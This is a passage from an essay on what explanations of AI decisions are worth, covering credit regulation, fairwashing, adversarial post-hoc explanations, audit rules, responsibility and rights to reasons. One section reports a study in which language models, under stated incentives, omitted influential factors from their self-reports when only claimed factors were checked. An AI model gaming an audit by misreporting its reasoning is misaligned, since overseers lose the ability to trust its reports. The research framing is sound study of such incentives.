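| Simple, five variables only | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Complex, agnostic description | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted description | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |

The targeted description removed the gap in approvals and raised the prediction error by about 10%, compared with 18% for the simple model. But average scores still differed by 4 points, so a gap in approvals might reappear at a cut-off other than 85%. In a second test, the regulator cared about how well the scores would hold up in a recession. The error was 0.1778 with no constraint, 0.1564 with the agnostic description and 0.1555 with the targeted one, which was barely better.

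Blattner and colleagues calculated how a lender would respond if it wanted only accurate scores; no real lender took part. The racial gap in their data is therefore a by-product of pursuing accuracy. A lender that wanted to discriminate could do so in the part of the model that the five variables don't describe. The result shows how much a regulator could gain from a well-chosen explanation if the lender responds as the theory predicts.

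### Why not just punish bad results?

A regulator could ignore explanations and fine companies whose models produce bad results. Blattner and colleagues expect a good system to include such fines, but point out that results arrive late and depend on luck as well as the companies' choices.

Suppose a sound model has a bad year 10% of the time and a shortcut model 30% of the time, but the shortcut model saves the company 10 a year. The fine for a bad year has to be 50 to cancel out that saving. A company that did everything right would then still pay 5 a year on average, and a cautious one might avoid useful models altogether.

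Explanations have the same weakness if they make sound models look suspicious. If auditors with explanations caught 30% of shortcuts but also mistakenly fined 10% of sound companies, taking the shortcut would raise a company's expected fine by only 8, so the company would still take the shortcut. Deterrence depends on the difference between the two rates. The heat maps that marked a planted tag on dog pictures about as strongly for sound models as for flawed ones would therefore deter almost nobody, however often they pointed at the tag.

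### When the company chooses the explanation

Blattner and colleagues assume that the regulator picks the description and that it is accurate. But the company often produces the explanation itself, and it has a stake in what the regulator concludes.

*Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) defines fairwashing as promoting the false perception that a model respects some ethical values. The researchers wrote a program that searches for short lists of if-then rules that mostly agree with a model's decisions but treat two groups more equally than the model does. A company could show an auditor one of these lists to explain its model.

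They tested the program on two models. The first used US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000, and its rate of favorable predictions differed by 13 points between men and women. The program found a list of rules that agreed with the model on 91% of people and had a gap of only 6 points. The second model predicted reoffending in Florida, with a gap of 17 points between racial groups. The program found a list with a gap of 8 points, but it agreed with the model on only 75% of people, so an auditor who compared the two might notice the mismatch.

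A high rate of agreement is weak protection, though. If a third of the people are women and the gap is 13 points, rules that get the model's decision wrong for 13% of the women can hide the entire gap and still agree with the model on almost 96% of all decisions.

Explanations for individuals were even easier to manipulate to hide unfairness. The program was tested on every woman whom the income model had rejected and whose similar cases showed a gap of more than 5 points. For each of them, it found rules that gave the same decision but showed no gap among those cases. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) later found, in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, that such explanations work for people outside the group they were made for and can carry over to other models, so they will be hard to detect.

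The company may not even need a special program. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that in an adversarial setting, such as a refused loan, a company using ordinary methods can choose the explanation method, its parameters, the exact model and sometimes the comparison data, and can defend each choice as reasonable.

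Their examples show how much these choices matter. On a standard set of credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. For a typical person, fewer than half of these still worked on another kind of model that had made the same decision about that person. On another dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, yet their SHAP explanations could differ even where the predictions were the same. Both groups of researchers showed what a company could do, but neither tested whether it would mislead an actual auditor.

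In the deterrence example, audits have to catch more than 25% of shortcuts to deter the company. If the company's choice of explanation removes more than half of the ten-point improvement in detection, the company will take the shortcut again. An ideal auditor would at least know that the company chose the explanation and discount it, but a real auditor might be reassured by it and catch fewer shortcuts than she would have without it.

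Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the company's explanations and test the model herself. This is mostly compatible with Blattner and colleagues, whose targeted description is a test that the regulator designs and calculates from the model's scores. Bordt and colleagues allow that such tests may resemble explanation methods, as long as the examiner designs and runs them. A company's own account of its model is much weaker evidence than a test of this kind.

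Even the regulator's own test works only if she sees the scores that the lender really uses, and a lender could show her one model and use another. According to *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), a company can also fool auditors by publishing a biased selection of its data as proof of fairness, and nobody yet knows how to design audits that withstand advanced manipulation.

### Which claims to check

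A regulator who accepts explanations from a company can rarely check all of them. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that checking the factors the company says mattered most rewards leaving factors out of the explanation.

In this setting, a language model reports how much each part of its input influenced its answer. A verifier replaces some of these parts and measures how often the answer changes. The penalty is the squared difference between the reported and measured influence.

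Suppose replacing either of two parts changes a model's answer half the time, and a verifier can check only one part, with three replacements. Three replacements give a noisy measurement, so an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.083. If the verifier checks only parts that the model reports as mattering, a report that neither part mattered gets no penalty. If the verifier instead picks a part at random, the expected penalty for that false report is 0.333, while the honest report's is still 0.083. The verifier can also mix the two rules, and in this example the honest report has the lower expected penalty when more than a quarter of the checks are random.

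Rewarding the model for each factor it reports doesn't solve the problem, because this also rewards naming factors that had no influence. Zhang and colleagues tested their predictions on five commercial language models. When they stated the payoffs explicitly, the models switched between silence and honesty almost every time the checking rule changed. This shows that the models can follow such incentives, but it isn't evidence that they hide factors in ordinary use.

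The same logic should apply to a bank that lists the reasons for its refusals, although Zhang and colleagues didn't study companies. If regulators examine only the reasons that banks give, banks will give few. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) models a more general problem in which agents can lie about private information and the overseer sets the probability of auditing each possible report. In one version, an audit detects that a report is false but doesn't reveal the truth. An overseer may therefore be able to deter false explanations without understanding the AI model.

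### The professional who has to answer for it

People who use a model are also accountable. A clinician who treats a patient on the model's advice may have to justify the treatment if the patient turns out to be healthy.

In *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues discuss responsibility gaps, cases in which an AI system contributes to a harm and nobody can properly be held responsible. They argue that closing such a gap often requires a human who is directly responsible for the particular decision. Since people are responsible only for what they understand well enough, that person must have an explanation of the AI's recommendation available. They think the best kind of explanation gives reasons for the recommendation, and they focus on cases where the human and the AI disagree.

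In the first section's example, the clinician does best by following the model even when her own reading disagrees with it. She can defend this by pointing to the model's track record. Doctors already act on blood tests whose chemistry they can't explain, and few people think this makes them less responsible.

That defense depends on the record, and a record from elsewhere doesn't justify treating this patient at the new hospital, where the model may rely on a scanner's texture. Schmidt and colleagues' argument is strongest there, because she has to judge whether she should follow the recommendation in this case. Testing the model on the hospital's own patients might support her decision as well as an explanation would, but it would not show why the model's recommendation differed from her own judgment.

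Explanations could instead shift blame onto people who can't check the model. A developer could say that the clinician saw the heat map and accepted the recommendation anyway. This can weaken the developer's incentive to fix a problem that no one else can fix.

Suppose a flaw in the model causes harm worth 20 a year, and fixing it would cost the developer 10. If courts make the developer pay for 60% of the harm, it owes 12 and fixes the flaw. If courts conclude from the heat map that the clinician should have noticed, and cut the developer's share to 30%, it owes only 6 and leaves the flaw in place. Clinicians and their hospitals pay the other 14.

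The explanation would then have to help clinicians prevent at least half of the harm just to make up for the repair the developer no longer makes. In the hospital experiment with the biased model, explanations did not reduce the harm.

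## Which purposes resist being written as a decision problem?

The analyst could put a value on learning, fault-finding, appeals and deterrence by adding later decisions, doubts about the model or other people to the clinician's single choice. Four other cases are harder to write as a decision problem. An institution may owe people reasons regardless of what they do with them. An explanation may reveal a failure that nobody had imagined, or it may change what somebody wants. And some decisions have no past data or correct answer to score them against.

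It helps to sort these cases by asking whether an explanation would still matter if it changed nobody's beliefs or actions, including those of the institution that gives it. If it wouldn't, its value must come through what people learn or do, and that can be put into a decision problem. In the example of the company and the fine, the auditor learned nothing from the explanations, but they mattered because they had led the company to build a sound model.

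Some explanations change what a person believes without affecting any decision. A man whose wife died in a hospital queue may want to know why a model ranked her as low risk, although no choice of his depends on it. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) defines the score as a function of the action and the state alone, so his knowing has no value by itself. The paper does allow problems in which the action is to report a belief and the score rewards accuracy. A researcher could therefore ask the man why the model ranked his wife as low risk and score his answer, but the score would measure his understanding rather than its value to him.

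### Reasons that an institution owes

The bank's reasons were worth 5.5 to the average refused applicant because some applicants used them to win appeals. If a refused applicant has since inherited a house and wants nothing more from the bank, the reasons can't change what she does, so they are worth nothing in her decision problem. The bank may still owe them to her.

Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, argues for a right to reasons. She follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who treats rights as limits on what individuals and institutions may do. To count as a right, a limit must protect a weighty and widespread interest against a threat, do so better than the alternatives, and impose a burden that nobody could reasonably reject. She calls the interest at stake informed self-advocacy, the ability to have a say in the rules, plan around them and get mistakes corrected. It matters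 most in hierarchies that people can't avoid, such as courts and welfare offices.

One of Vredenburgh's examples is an Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments, which took a person's yearly income and spread it evenly over the year's fortnights. Suppose that benefits stop above $800 a fortnight, and that a fruit picker earns $2,600 in each of ten fortnights and nothing in the other sixteen. Her average is $1,000, so the system treats her as never entitled to benefits, although she was entitled to them in sixteen fortnights. She can see the mistake from a one-sentence description of the rule. Vredenburgh concludes that people can often hold an institution to account with a general description of its rules, without a detailed account of their own case.

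She also thinks that evidence alone is not enough. Kyle Behm, the job-seeker who failed a personality test, learned his score from a friend, and his father, a retired lawyer, recognized grounds for a complaint. Most people have no lawyer in the family, and they might learn that an employer rejected them over a credit score without knowing that the employer was using it to measure trustworthiness, or that it does so badly. They need the employer's reasons for using the score.

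Commenting on a proposed rule, changing plans and filing a complaint are all choices people can make using an explanation, and Vredenburgh says that false explanations are useless or harmful for these purposes. So most of what she defends would fit into a broader decision problem.

The way a right settles conflicts doesn't fit a decision problem. In the appeal example, giving reasons gained 550 for every 100 refused applicants. If silence were worth 600 to the bank, adding up the payoffs would favor silence. A right to reasons would still require the bank to give them unless the burden on it were intolerable. An analyst can respect the right by removing silent refusal from the bank's possible actions, but the calculation can't justify removing it.

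Colaner (2022), in *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?*, accepts that explanations serve fairness, trust and accountability, but argues that they also have value in themselves because unexplainable systems can be dehumanizing. He offers separate arguments from participation, knowledge and actualization. If "dehumanizing" means that such systems damage people, for example by making them passive, researchers can look for that damage as an outcome. But the wrong may instead lie in the treatment itself, in which case there may be no outcome to find.

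*When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives an example of a wrong of this second sort. A coach picks a track team by the color of the runners' sneakers. He applies his rule consistently, but it does nothing to help him win, and the textbook argues that deciding important matters this way disrespects the people affected. The disrespect would remain whether or not the runners knew the rule. The coach owes them a sensible rule first, and an explanation is one way to check that he has one. An accurate heat map of the weight a model gave to sneaker color would not justify the choice of team.

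Similarly, MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy* summarizes a paper in which Seth Lazar argues that people must be able to know about governing power and challenge it if necessary. An institution meets or fails this condition before anyone reads an explanation, so the value of a particular explanation to its reader can't show whether the condition is met.

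Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, describe explaining as a moral duty, which they think gives a fuller moral picture than talk of rights. A decision problem can include fulfilling a duty among the institution's own actions. In the appeal example, giving reasons cost the bank about 0.7 per refused applicant, so a bank that valued fulfilling its duty at 1 per applicant would give them. But the value of the explanation would then no longer depend on what anybody learns from it, and the analyst would have to set the 1 by an ethical judgment made outside the decision problem.

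*No right to an explanation* argues that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no right to one. Medicine gives this view some support. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anybody understood how it worked, and few people think they wronged their patients. But those doctors could give a good reason for the prescription, because aspirin reliably relieved pain. The case suggests that doctors don't owe patients an account of how a drug works, but it doesn't show that they owe them no reason at all.

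### Failures that nobody has imagined

The statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics* gave personal probability an axiomatic basis, thought his theory applied only to what he called small worlds, where the decision-maker can consider all the relevant possibilities in advance. He thought nobody could plan even a picnic by considering everything that might happen. Every rational benchmark describes a small world, because the researcher has to list the states in advance.

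Suppose the clinician at the new hospital considers only two models possible, a sound one whose heat map marks the lungs and a shortcut model whose heat map marks the edge of the film. She then sees a heat map that marks the date printed in the corner. Neither model could have produced it, so Bayes' rule requires her to divide zero by zero. She can't update her probabilities and has to write a new list of possible models.

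We can still ask how much someone gains by learning of a new possibility, if somebody else knows the full list. Suppose the clinician has never heard of shortcuts, so she follows every prediction. An outside researcher knows what share of the models in use rely on a shortcut. As before, a sound model is right 90% of the time, a shortcut model 50% and the clinician 70%.

| Models that rely on a shortcut | Unaware of shortcuts | Aware, no heat map | Aware, with heat map |
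|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

When half the models rely on a shortcut, knowing about shortcuts is worth nothing by itself, because she is right 70% of the time whether or not she follows the model. The heat map is also worth nothing if she doesn't know what a mark on the edge could mean. Knowing about shortcuts and having the heat map are together worth 0.10. When 80% of the models rely on a shortcut, knowing about shortcuts is worth 0.12 by itself, because she stops following a model that probably relies on one, and the heat map adds another 0.04.

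The clinician's shortfall is a behavioral loss, which awareness removes. The 0.12 is not an information gain, because the ideal agent has always known about shortcuts and starts at 0.70. But the researcher can measure the behavioral loss only if he knows about the shortcut himself. If he doesn't, and relies on data from the old hospital, he will calculate a benchmark of 0.90 and notice no problem.

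Awareness can also do harm. Suppose only 20% of models rely on a shortcut, but an explanation makes her aware of this possibility and she guesses that 60% do. She then relies on her own reading and is right 70% of the time instead of 82%. She is especially likely to misjudge a possibility she has only just heard of, because she has no data on how common it is.

Nobody can value a particular surprise beforehand, but an organization can keep a record of past ones. If 3 of its last 50 audits found a flaw that wasn't on the checklist, and each flaw would have cost 100 on average, then looking beyond the checklist was worth 6 per audit. To work out how much of that value came from explanations, the organization would need to know how many of the flaws it would have found anyway. The estimate also applies to future audits only if future surprises resemble past ones, and it leaves out flaws that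 the audits missed.

### Explanations that change what a person wants

In the comments on Hullman's blog post, an AI counselor advises a student against physics. The student already wanted to stand up to a department that mistreats women, but she might instead have formed that wish only when she read the explanation.

If the explanation then leads her to choose physics whenever the reason is mistreatment, she loses 0.10 by the payoffs she had beforehand and gains 0.05 by the payoffs she has afterwards. Both calculations are correct. The framework can't value anything without a payoff function, and it doesn't determine which of the two should count.

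If we always used the earlier payoffs, learning to care about something new could never count as a benefit, but always using the later ones would reward manipulation. For example, a lender's explanation might make a borrower fond of an expensive loan, and judged by her new payoffs, the explanation would have helped her. The right question seems to be which payoffs she would endorse if she understood how the explanation had influenced her, but we can't answer it from her choices alone.

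A change in values can also look like a mistake about the facts. Hullman and colleagues point out that a scoring rule gives each action a meaning by fixing the range of beliefs for which that action is best. Suppose a student has a 40% chance of regretting the other subject. If only regret counts and she chooses physics, she must believe her chance of regretting it is below 40%. If standing up to the department is worth 0.30 to her, she may believe it is anything up to 70%. A researcher who still scored her on regret alone would conclude that she had misread the statistics.

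Hullman and colleagues found a simpler version of this problem in published research. Of 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions, only 10 gave participants enough information, in at least one condition, to work out the best choice. In the other 29, some apparent mistakes may have been reasonable answers to a different question.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes the opposite danger, which he calls value collapse. When people adopt an explicit, simplified statement of their values, they may stop noticing what it leaves out. A counseling program that reports a chance of regret for every subject could have this effect. Suppose the student did care about standing up to the department, but comes to think only about regret. She now always takes the other subject and expects 0.60. A study that measured regret would record an improvement of 0.10 over the student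 who chose physics out of indignation, but by her fuller values she is 0.05 worse off.

Hullman and colleagues' requirements apply to controlled studies. Telling participants the scoring rule is reasonable in an experiment, but it doesn't imply that the score includes everything a participant cares about. The risk of value collapse is greater when a university uses the score from such a study to choose the software that advises its students.

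### Decisions without past data or a correct answer

Felin argues in *AI and Actor-Specific Decisions* that people should not delegate certain decisions to AI. These decisions are forward-looking, specific to the individual, heavy on reasoning, and experimental, meaning that someone has to act in the world to produce the relevant data. Felin writes about delegation, but a person who makes such a decision herself may still consult a model and want its advice explained.

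Suppose a hospital director is deciding whether to open a type of ward that nobody in her region has tried. The payoff is 100 if the ward succeeds and −60 if it fails. A model trained on other ventures advises against opening it, but doesn't take into account that a nearby hospital is about to close, which the director knows. If the advice is based on low demand, she can discount it, and she puts the chance of success at 50%. If it is based on a shortage of nurses, she agrees with it and puts the chance at 20%. She thinks the two reasons are equally likely.

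Without the model's reasons, she puts the chance of success at 35%. Opening the ward has an expected payoff of 35 − 39 = −4, so she doesn't open it. With the reasons, she opens it only if the advice rests on low demand, in which case the expected payoff is 20. The explanation therefore raises her expected payoff by 10.

This is an ordinary information gain, and Savage's theory lets her calculate it from personal probabilities without any past data. But nobody else can check the 10. The decision happens once, so a researcher can't estimate a joint distribution or compare directors who saw the reasons with directors who didn't. Another director might reasonably start from different probabilities and get a different value.

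Felin's other criteria fit the framework to different degrees. If the director can open a small trial ward first, what she learns from it has a continuation value, like the tests that the doctor learned to read. Reasoning is harder to include. The ideal agent reasons instantly and without effort, so an explanation that helps the director think can add value only by reducing her behavioral loss. Measuring that reduction requires the benchmark, which nobody can estimate here.

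Felin also claims that the first-person view needed for such decisions can't be modeled from data about populations. The example supports him only in part. The director could tell the model about the closure, but she couldn't give it a record of similar cases because there isn't one.

Other decisions have plenty of data but no correct answer, even afterwards. Hullman and colleagues require that somebody can determine the true state in every case. The textbook on automated decisions mentions software that grades creative essays by imitating human graders. To benchmark explanations of this software, a researcher has to treat the graders' marks as the truth. If an explanation revealed that the software rewards long sentences, students could use it to get better marks, and this would raise the explanation's score on the benchmark. An explanation that showed why the graders' standards were poor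 would earn no score for doing so, because those standards define the correct answer.

### A payoff for everything

Defenders of the framework can reply that an analyst can include any of these values, for example by adding a payoff for being told if people care about that. Critics can answer that this makes the theory trivial, because if every explanation scores well under some decision problem, scoring well is no evidence that an explanation is good.

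Blackwell's theorem shows that if a signal isn't a garbling of the information a person already has, it raises an ideal agent's payoff in some decision problem. So the claim that an explanation is useful for some decision means only that it isn't a garbling, and a researcher who wants to say more has to name the decision. The theorem also implies that no choice of payoffs makes a heat map useful to an ideal agent who could compute it herself.

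The limit holds because payoffs depend only on actions and states. A payoff for receiving an explanation breaks this condition. If showing any explanation added 0.05 to the payoff, the clinician's benchmark would rise from 0.90 to 0.95, even if the explanation had no content.

This suggests that an added payoff should depend on what people do and what is true, so that it gives credit to some explanations and not to others. The student's 0.30 for standing up to the department is a term of this kind, and a researcher can check it. If she values standing up to the department that much, she should accept up to 30 percentage points more risk of regret for the same cause in other choices. If she won't, the term was probably made up to rescue the explanation. A term for the mere presence of an explanation can't be checked this way.

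### Weighing the problems a listener is likely to face

Philosophers of science faced the same charge of emptiness long before explainable AI. Bas van Fraassen argued that what counts as a relevant explanation depends on the context. Kitcher and Salmon objected in 1987 that, with a suitably chosen notion of relevance, anything could explain anything. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* tries to answer this objection while keeping explanation dependent on context.

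In this account, an explanation has to cite an actual cause, which excludes most candidates. Among causes, the better explanation is the one that helps the listener more with his decisions. The paper uses an old example in which a physician attributes a death to hemorrhage, a barrister to a negligent driver, a carriage-builder to a defective brake and a planner to tall shrubs at the turning. Each cites part of the same causal story to a different audience. If the physician had happened to see the crash and a court asked her whether the driver was distracted, talking about internal injuries would be unhelpful.

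When the speaker doesn't know which decision the listener faces, she can weight each possible decision by its probability. Suppose a thatched house burns down in a drought, and a neighbor asks why. He doesn't know whether such fires come from thatch alone, drought alone, both together or either one, and he thinks the four are equally likely. In fact, such fires require both. His own roof is thatched, and he is deciding whether to replace it. Replacing it is worth 0, and keeping it is worth −1 if thatch contributes to fires and 1 if it doesn't.

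"Because of the thatch" rules out drought alone, and "because of the drought" rules out thatch alone, so the two answers are equally informative. They aren't equally useful. The neighbor in this model tends to choose the better-looking action without always doing so. His probability of choosing action $a$ after message $m$ is

$$\pi(a\mid m)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[R(a)\mid m]\big)$$

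where $R$ is the payoff and a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. The paper also considers a neighbor who may instead be deciding whether to move away from the drought, with payoffs that mirror those for the roof. With $\beta = 1$, and a neighbor who takes each answer literally, the two answers change his expected payoff as follows:

| Chance that he is deciding about the roof | "Because of the thatch" | "Because of the drought" |
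|---|---|---|
| 100% | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| 80% | +0.08 | −0.01 |
| 50% | +0.03 | +0.03 |

A true answer can do harm. If he is deciding about the roof, hearing about the drought makes him think thatch is more likely to be harmless, so he keeps the roof more often. An ideal agent would gain nothing from either answer, because keeping the roof already looks like a bad bet and the agent would replace it anyway. In the benchmark's terms, the 0.11 is therefore a reduction in behavioral loss.

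If the speaker has no idea what the listener will do, the paper defaults to a "manipulation game", in which the listener picks one factor to change and scores a point whenever changing it would change the outcome. Suppose 20% of houses have thatch and there is a drought 70% of the time. If a fire needs both, changing the roof makes a difference 70% of the time and ending the drought only 20%, so the speaker should mention the thatch. If either is enough, the figures are 30% and 80%, so she should mention the drought. The paper cites a growing body of experiments in which people favor the rarer cause when both are necessary and the more common one when either is enough, so the default has some basis in how people explain things.

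Researchers could apply the same discipline to AI explanations. Before testing any method, they could ask refused applicants what they did next, then weight reapplying, checking records and appealing by the share of applicants who did each. They would use the same weights for every method. A researcher could no longer make a disappointing heat map look useful by inventing a task that suits it, since hardly any applicants would report having done that task.

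The account assumes a listener who starts with a fixed list of possibilities, so it doesn't cover listeners who are unaware of some possibility. It also assumes a speaker who knows the truth and wants to help. In one of its examples, Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, whose birthday he forgot the week before, and asks a friend why Charlie is cross. The friend says, "Because you were late." Bob already knew he was late, but he can infer that the birthday isn't the problem, because a helpful friend would have mentioned it. A refused applicant whose letter mentions only her income might likewise infer that nothing else counted against her, but she would be relying on the bank to be as helpful as Bob's friend.

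The paper also stresses that the listener's decision problem can be very abstract. This extends the account to people like the widower, who can't act on what he learns but may want to know what would have saved his wife. The manipulation game can score that knowledge, but it assigns no value to telling somebody what she already knows in full. Suppose a friend at the bank has shown the applicant her entire file, so the bank's own letter would tell her nothing new. Anyone who thinks the bank still owes her the letter values something that no set of weights can represent.
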